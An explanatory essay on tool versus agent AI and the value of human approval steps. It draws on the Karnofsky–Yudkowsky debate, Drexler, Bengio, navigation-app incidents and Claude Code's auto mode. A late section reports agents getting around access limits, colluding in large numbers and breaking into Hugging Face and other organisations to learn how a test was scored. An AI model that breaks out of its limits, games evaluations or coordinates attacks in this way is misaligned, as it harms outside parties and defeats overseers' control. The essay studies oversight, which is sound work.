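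How far ahead an agent plans and how often it revises the plan are separate choices, and treating them separately narrows the disagreement. An agent can plan the whole remaining task, take the first step, check the result and replan the rest, much as a robotaxi does several times a second. This avoids both short-sighted choices and outdated plans, but it uses the most computing. The extra computing brings little benefit for a database query, but when an experiment costs €1,000 per round, a few extra cents for planning hardly matter.

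### Gwern's case for agents

Gwern begins with what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can perform at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool, so it matches the tool where acting is useless and does better where acting helps. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration.

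Those conditions matter in practice. Gemini's step-by-step agent could in principle have followed the same plan as the full-plan agent, but it scored 15 points lower on one set of database questions. Having more options helps a system only if it chooses well among them. Gwern could reply, quite possibly correctly, that this was a fault in one model and that training will remove it. But his argument is about the best possible agent, and a laboratory has to choose from the agents it can get. The laboratory may also prefer a system that has no connection to the reactor over one that is connected but has been trained to leave it alone.

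His next premise is that agents learn better because they choose their own data. His examples range from a neural network that decides which part of an image to examine to a program that picks its own training examples or experiments. The premise is sound, but a tool can also do much of this choosing, because it happens inside a calculation. When a program picks experiments, a person can pass the results back to it, as in the temperature search.

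The best reply is that some choices come too fast for a person to approve each one, as when a program selects thousands of training examples a second. The advantage in learning is therefore mostly an advantage in speed when the choices affect the outside world.

Gwern uses automated share trading to show how a person can limit speed. If the person accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the program can never make decisions more than twice as fast. He concedes that without people involved, nobody may understand a fault until the firm has lost a lot of money. In chess, he writes, grandmasters who played with the help of a program at first chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 their mistakes, even misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly lost them games.

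People could stop being useful in research, as they did in chess, and a person who only approves proposals may gradually lose the skill to judge them. But chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so everyone could see when people no longer helped. METR's test designs show that people are still useful for work that depends on judgement. Gwern's argument is already convincing for quick, repetitive rounds with a reliable score.

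### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that advanced AI needs one long-running agent at its centre. He describes AI as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Research and development also consists of tasks, so services can automate it piece by piece, including the development of new services. Agents may be among the products, but progress doesn't depend on them.

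For the chemist, one service would search the literature, another would predict yields, a third would design the next plate, and a fourth would analyse the results. The chemist would decide what to pursue. Many existing research systems have roughly these parts, so the premise that research can be divided seems right.

Services that each stop after their own task can still form an agent when joined together. Under the definition used here, the whole system is an agent if a program passes each result to the next service and starts another round. Drexler's contents page lists the conditions for avoiding unintended agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

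Dividing the work among agents can also make the results worse. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes 180 experiments by researchers at Google and MIT that compared single agents with groups. On financial research, where separate agents could study news, company filings and risks at the same time, a group did about 80 percent better than the best single agent. On planning tasks where each step changed the situation for the next, all the groups did 40 to 70 percent worse. Running a series of experiments is closer to these planning tasks, although reading and analysis within one round can often run in parallel.

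This evidence doesn't refute Drexler, because those groups split one job among several agents, while his services would have narrower roles and people would handle strategy. He also argues that people can guide and monitor research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. In the chemist's example, the machine would run all 20 rounds in 40 hours, and the chemist, reading the results 16 hours late, would be eight rounds behind. That delay is acceptable if a bad round wastes €100 of chemicals, but not if it can destroy the reactor.

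### Bengio's predictor

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would report probabilities, so users could see how uncertain an answer was.

A predictor like this could help choose experiments without running any. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two theories of why a catalyst fails. For a test in dry air, one theory predicts success with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. For a test at high pressure, both theories predict success with probability 0.7, so the gain is zero. The predictor only has to answer questions for the chemist to see that the dry-air test is the one to run.

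Tallinn's objection from 2011 applies here too, since a few lines of code could send the top-ranked experiment straight to a robot. Part of Bengio's answer is that the predictor itself would have no goal that this would serve. The predictor could also estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and block it if the risk is too high, though that setup would still have an agent running the loop.

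A scientific objection seems harder to answer, because the gain is calculated from only the theories on the predictor's list. If both theories about the catalyst are wrong, the supposedly useless test at high pressure might be the one that shows it. The predictor can keep generating theories, and the chemist can reserve a few tests for results that everyone expects, but neither guarantees that the right theory will appear.

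The proposal also doesn't shorten the chemist's 16 hours. A good predictor and an attentive person would do almost as well as an agent if each round took two weeks. They would fall far behind if rounds took five minutes, unless the predictor output a whole policy that a simple machine could follow.

### Scoring the 2011 forecast

On 22 June 2011, Karnofsky wrote to Tallinn that practically all software so far "makes predictions & gives suggestions" as a partner to people. He thought the same should be expected of AGI by default. Software would keep working this way until people connected it to something that acts, which he thought they did only once they were very confident it was safe.

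This still describes fairly well how most people use AI at work. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 study cited by The Decoder, surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams. It found that simple, tightly constrained systems under close human supervision were still the norm, and that almost all the agents reported to people. The survey is a year old in a field that changes quickly, and it covered people who already worked with agents, so it can't show how common agents are among all software.

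The boundary between suggesting and acting has also become less clear. The Decoder describes how OpenAI's o3 model, when asked about a picture, searched the web, wrote code to zoom in and searched again before it answered. A loop produced the suggestion the user saw, as with FutureHouse's literature searches.

His expectation about safety has held up poorly. In a 2025 test, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every agent. Companies use agents anyway and try to limit the damage with restricted access and extra confirmations. Waymo has much more evidence for the safety of the driverless cars it has put on public roads, but it still had to take them off the freeways twice in 2026. People evidently let software act in the world if the benefits look large enough, even when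 they have only modest confidence in its safety.

Karnofsky was more accurate about AI development, at least in part. On 21 June he predicted that developers would ask an early AGI for improvements and consider them, or build specialised systems that ran loops to improve particular parts. Agents that speed up the training of a small language model fit the second description well. Tallinn expected developers to use an early AGI as a programmer, because software teams are always short of good programmers. Figures from OpenAI and Google show staff giving their models this kind of work.

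People on the Effective Altruism Forum disagreed about how well the forecast had held up in an April 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become more general than the supporters of tools expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Daniel Kokotajlo thought development was already heading towards agents. He would consider himself very wrong if, five years later, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to act and respond over long periods without people, unless this was because people had agreed to hold back. That deadline is April 2028, but agents have already spent six days running their own experiments, so he is very unlikely to be proved wrong by that test.

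## What a person can check before a plan is carried out

A tool leaves the decision to a person, which is a safeguard only if the person can tell a good plan from a bad one. Suppose a program proposes each round of the chemist's experiments, and 1 percent of its proposals would ruin a €20,000 instrument. If the chemist recognises half of these in time, the approval step saves on average

0.01 × 0.5 × €20,000 = €100 per round,

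minus the cost of the chemist's time and of any good proposals rejected by mistake. A chemist who recognises only one bad proposal in ten saves €20. If a bad proposal can do no worse than waste €200 of chemicals, even the attentive chemist saves just €1 per round, which doesn't pay for 15 minutes of reading.

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky's essay in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion, but had made little progress in stating it precisely. Much of his reply concerns the chance that the person notices, which is 0.5 in this calculation.

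### Yudkowsky's four missing parts

Yudkowsky argued that Karnofsky's pseudocode looked simple because it left out the hard parts. He counted four, and called them "magical", by which he meant that nobody had yet explained how they would work:

1. an understanding of what the user wants
2. a model of the world that predicts the consequences of an action
3. a search that finds a good plan without examining every possible one
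4. a way to explain the plan to the user.

A route planner has a simple version of all four parts. The user enters a destination, a road graph serves as the model of the world, contraction hierarchies search for a route, and a line on a map serves as the explanation. In 2012, nobody knew how to build any of the four for a planner that could take on any problem, such as curing a disease. Language models have since become good at working out what a request means, but research agents still often choose the wrong experiments.

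The approval step depends most directly on the explanation. Yudkowsky's example was Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Suppose it recommends a pawn move and predicts that the player will otherwise lose. The full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences, each ending in a position scored by a formula, so the player can only trust the advice or ignore it. In another example, a planner outputs a DNA sequence that it predicts will produce a protein that cures cancer, and the reader can't even verify that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

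The planner's designers could respond by giving higher scores to plans that people understand. Yudkowsky expected this to cause new problems, because the program would then choose its words by their effect on the reader. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and removes the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky didn't claim that this particular failure was certain. It could happen only with a program that compares possible answers by what the reader will do, and an ordinary route planner doesn't do that.

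Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's view that practically all software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's approval, cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overestimate how many programs prompt them for input, because those are the ones they notice. He thought programs act on their own because human advice usually costs too much or helps too little, as it does for the chemist with €200 of chemicals at stake.

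### Karnofsky's answer

In the comments, Karnofsky described how people might check a very capable planner. He supposed that someone had found a practical approximation to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. The program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, but would contain no instructions for carrying it out. People would examine the policy and adjust the program if the policy looked destructive. Once a policy looked safe, they would carry it out by other means, and they could automate more of the process after enough good results.

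Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a poor basis for this, since nobody could tell what its internal models represented. His objection to the questions about effects applies to other planners too. Suppose one of two plans for getting someone's grandmother out of a burning house would destroy her music collection. The user would want to know about the collection, but every plan also has countless effects that nobody cares about. A program can't list them all, so it has to know what people value to choose which ones to report.

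Karnofsky accepted that these problems weren't trivial, but pointed out that developers of ordinary software had repeatedly solved them. Google Maps works with limited data, and he couldn't have understood a printout of its calculations. But it still predicts well how to get from one place to another, and its map shows users the predicted trip. Developers improve such programs by looking at the output and trying again. He asked why this would stop working for AGI, especially as the alternative, proving a program safe before running it, seemed slower and harder.

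Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Maps proved little, because Maps is far simpler than a human brain. As a harder case, he gave the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, so finding out why it recommended a particular film would be much harder. Karnofsky's intuition was that its developers did have good ways to find out, and he said he might look into it. Yudkowsky planned to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers. He expected this to account for perhaps 30 percent of the total trouble, and thought his plans might fail on this point.

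Karnofsky was right that people can often check an answer without following the calculation. A driver doesn't need to understand Dijkstra's algorithm to see that the line on the map ends in the wrong town. This can be true even for difficult problems. A solution to a Rubik's Cube may look like a meaningless series of twists, but anyone can follow them and see whether they solve the cube. A good interface helps less when there is no easy test. The player can test the pawn move only by playing on, and a laboratory can test a two-year research plan only by doing at least some of the research.

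### Routes that people followed anyway

A driver can see a whole route before leaving, yet people have followed routes into the sea, onto railway tracks and up private driveways. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding “Death by GPS”*, collected English-language news reports from 2010 onwards about serious incidents in which a navigation device or app played a part. They found 408 relevant articles, removed the duplicates and opinion columns, and were left with 158 separate incidents. About 28 percent of the incidents were fatal, killing 52 people in total, and another 15 percent caused serious injuries. The rest mostly involved damaged property, trouble with the law or a lot of lost time. For example, some skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, ended up 715 km away in a town called Plagne.

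The skiers could have caught their mistake by looking at the whole route before they left. Most of the other problems were harder to see on a screen. Among the incidents that news reports described in enough detail to identify a technical cause, 53 percent involved missing or incorrect information about a road. The most common gaps were the road's physical condition, such as its surface or width (30 incidents), and the clearance under a bridge (17). Only five incidents involved roads or places that were missing from the map or drawn wrongly. A lorry driver may therefore approve a route under a bridge without learning that the bridge is too low, because the route, like the plan for rescuing the grandmother, leaves out the effect that matters.

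Drivers can check the route again once they see the road, but this often failed too. Of the drivers whose origin was known, 78 percent were outside their home region. People away from home depend most on the app and are least able to recognise a bad route. One driver who ended up in a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". A British family in Australia took a muddy, unsealed road because they thought the device had found a major shortcut, and were stranded for four days.

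Checking the screen can also be dangerous. Distraction played a part in 21 of the deadly incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature not needed for navigation, such as zooming in or looking for somewhere to eat.

The study can't show how often navigation apps lead people into danger, because nobody counted the trips that went well. Newspapers may also report fatal incidents more often than minor ones, so the true share of incidents that are fatal is probably lower. The causes are more informative than the percentages. Lin and colleagues recommend that map companies leave a road out of route planning until they know its surface and clearance height, and that apps take the vehicle and the weather into account. They have little faith in the general warning to pay attention that devices show at startup. Their proposals would mostly improve the plan, so less depends on the person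 checking it.

### Judging research ideas on paper

A research proposal is harder to judge than a route because much of what matters is still unknown. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured how well experts judge proposals. They had researchers carry out ideas that other experts had already scored on paper.

They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic that the researcher had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. All of them concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers didn't know where their ideas came from. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the proposed method, and they spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it. A group of 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know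 the source of the ideas, then scored the finished projects. The average scores out of 10 were:

| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure when judged on paper, but lower on every measure after the researchers had carried the ideas out. The overall score of the AI ideas fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and that difference of 1.35 points is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.004). With only 43 projects, however, the human ideas' final lead could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas on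 paper, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse.

In most cases, an idea's score on paper also correlated only weakly with its score after the work was done, so using the scores on paper to choose which projects to fund would have helped little.

The reviews help explain this. People who read only the proposals tended to assume the methods would work, although one admitted that a paper's success was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers of the finished projects saw the actual results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier reviewers had mostly overlooked. Some AI ideas had proposed impressive but impractical studies. Six called for people, such as native speakers of various languages, to rate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. When Si and colleagues excluded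 those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model by now, and prompting is a small part of research. Newer models may well write better proposals, but experts might still find them hard to judge, and more persuasive writing could make that harder.

Another language model could do the judging, but its verdict would also need checking. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models vary widely as judges from task to task and need to be validated against human ratings. When reviewing papers, they also focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty compared with expert reviewers.

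This is a reason for the chemist to approve a small first experiment instead of a two-year plan. The result is more reliable evidence than the proposal, and the chemist can use it when deciding what to approve next. However, when people approve one step at a time, they stop paying attention.

### How people use the approval step

The best data on approvals come from programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

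One way to test people's attention is to include a request they should refuse. Anthropic reported a study with 1,053 paid testers, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check, auto mode, would have blocked 89 percent of these commands.

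Suppose a dangerous command needs to pass both the person and the automatic check, and the two make mistakes independently. The share that gets through is then

0.864 × 0.11 = 9.5 percent,

compared with 11 percent for the automatic check alone. The person would have to answer every request to stop an extra 1.5 percent of the dangerous commands.

Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and paid testers had less to lose than people working on their own files. Even so, 13.6 percent is very low for commands meant to be obviously dangerous.

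Since 14 August, auto mode has been the default on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it goes back to asking the user.

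Willison agrees that this is better than constant clicking, but he is less sure about malicious instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page. A company hired by Anthropic tested 72 such scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample, zero failures in 72 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent.

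People who don't approve every action can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions and found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical information.

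The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3 times, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Some of the interventions they stopped making were therefore probably unnecessary.

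People may find it hardest to supervise the work that most needs judgement. Anthropic studied agents built by its customers and found some human involvement in 87 percent of the agents' calls to other programs on the simplest tasks, and 67 percent on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Long stretches of work are also getting longer. The typical turn in Claude Code lasted 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months.

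Almost half of the customers' program calls were for software engineering, where someone can often run the code to see whether it works. Watching an agent and interrupting it may work less well in a laboratory, where a mistake can use up the sample before anyone notices. One of the riskier activities in the data was moving containers of sodium metal, which is highly reactive, in laboratories. It scored 4.8 out of 10 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy, so the agents seem to have been following fairly explicit instructions. Anthropic couldn't tell which actions were real and which were simulated.

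An agent could ask a person to approve its overall plan, and after that only the actions that nobody can undo, to avoid wearing people out with requests. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled program calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would need approval for about 8 in every 1,000 actions. But those 8 are hard to recognise, because an ordinary-looking command may delete the only copy of a file.

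### When nobody checks

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

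There have been similar cases. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, going back to April. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped a training run in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside software.

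Nobody had given the agents permission to do these things. A person who saw a proposal to break into another company's systems to learn how a test was scored could easily have refused it, without having to follow billions of chess positions. But they would first have had to find it among 70,000 messages and files, which would take 194 hours to read at ten seconds each. The study of the paid testers suggests that a tired reader might approve the attack anyway. The companies had relied on technical limits to contain the agents, and those failed too. Because the newest models are so good at getting through firewalls, Willison is looking for ways to run agents without access to anything that could do harm.

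A tool can produce the same bad plan as an agent, but the plan stays on the screen until somebody acts on it. A wrong answer is better than a wrong action mainly because this delay gives people time to notice the mistake. A driver given a bad route can notice it before leaving, and often during the drive. An agent carries out its mistake at once and may take hundreds of further steps based on it before anyone checks.

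Tools and agents differ less in reach, since both can harm outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test, yet it suffered the attack, and 13 of the crashes in the navigation study involved pedestrians or cyclists. A wrong bridge height in a map can also mislead every lorry driver who uses the app, but those drivers decide separately, and some will see the warning sign and turn round. If hundreds of copies of an agent share a fault, they may all act on it before a person has seen the first result.

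A wrong answer is also easier to take back than a wrong action. The user can ignore the answer or ask again, but somebody has to undo the action, if that is possible at all. Cancelling an unwanted appointment made through Google Maps might cost a fee, but nobody can make stolen data secret again. An answer loses this advantage once a person has acted on it. The approval step that comes with a tool did not prevent the deaths of the drivers who followed their devices.

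A user's review of a plan gives no protection when the user wants to cause harm. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, Karnofsky mentioned "how do I develop superweapons" as a question that programmers might ask his proposed planner. Someone who asks this to cause harm will approve the plan because it is dangerous. Any check then has to happen before the program answers, either by limiting who can use it or by having it refuse. A predictor like Bengio's Scientist AI could perhaps estimate the risk of giving an answer, much as it would for an agent's action. It would still have to distinguish a chemist who wants to avoid making a toxic gas by accident from someone who wants to make it, though both may ask the same question.
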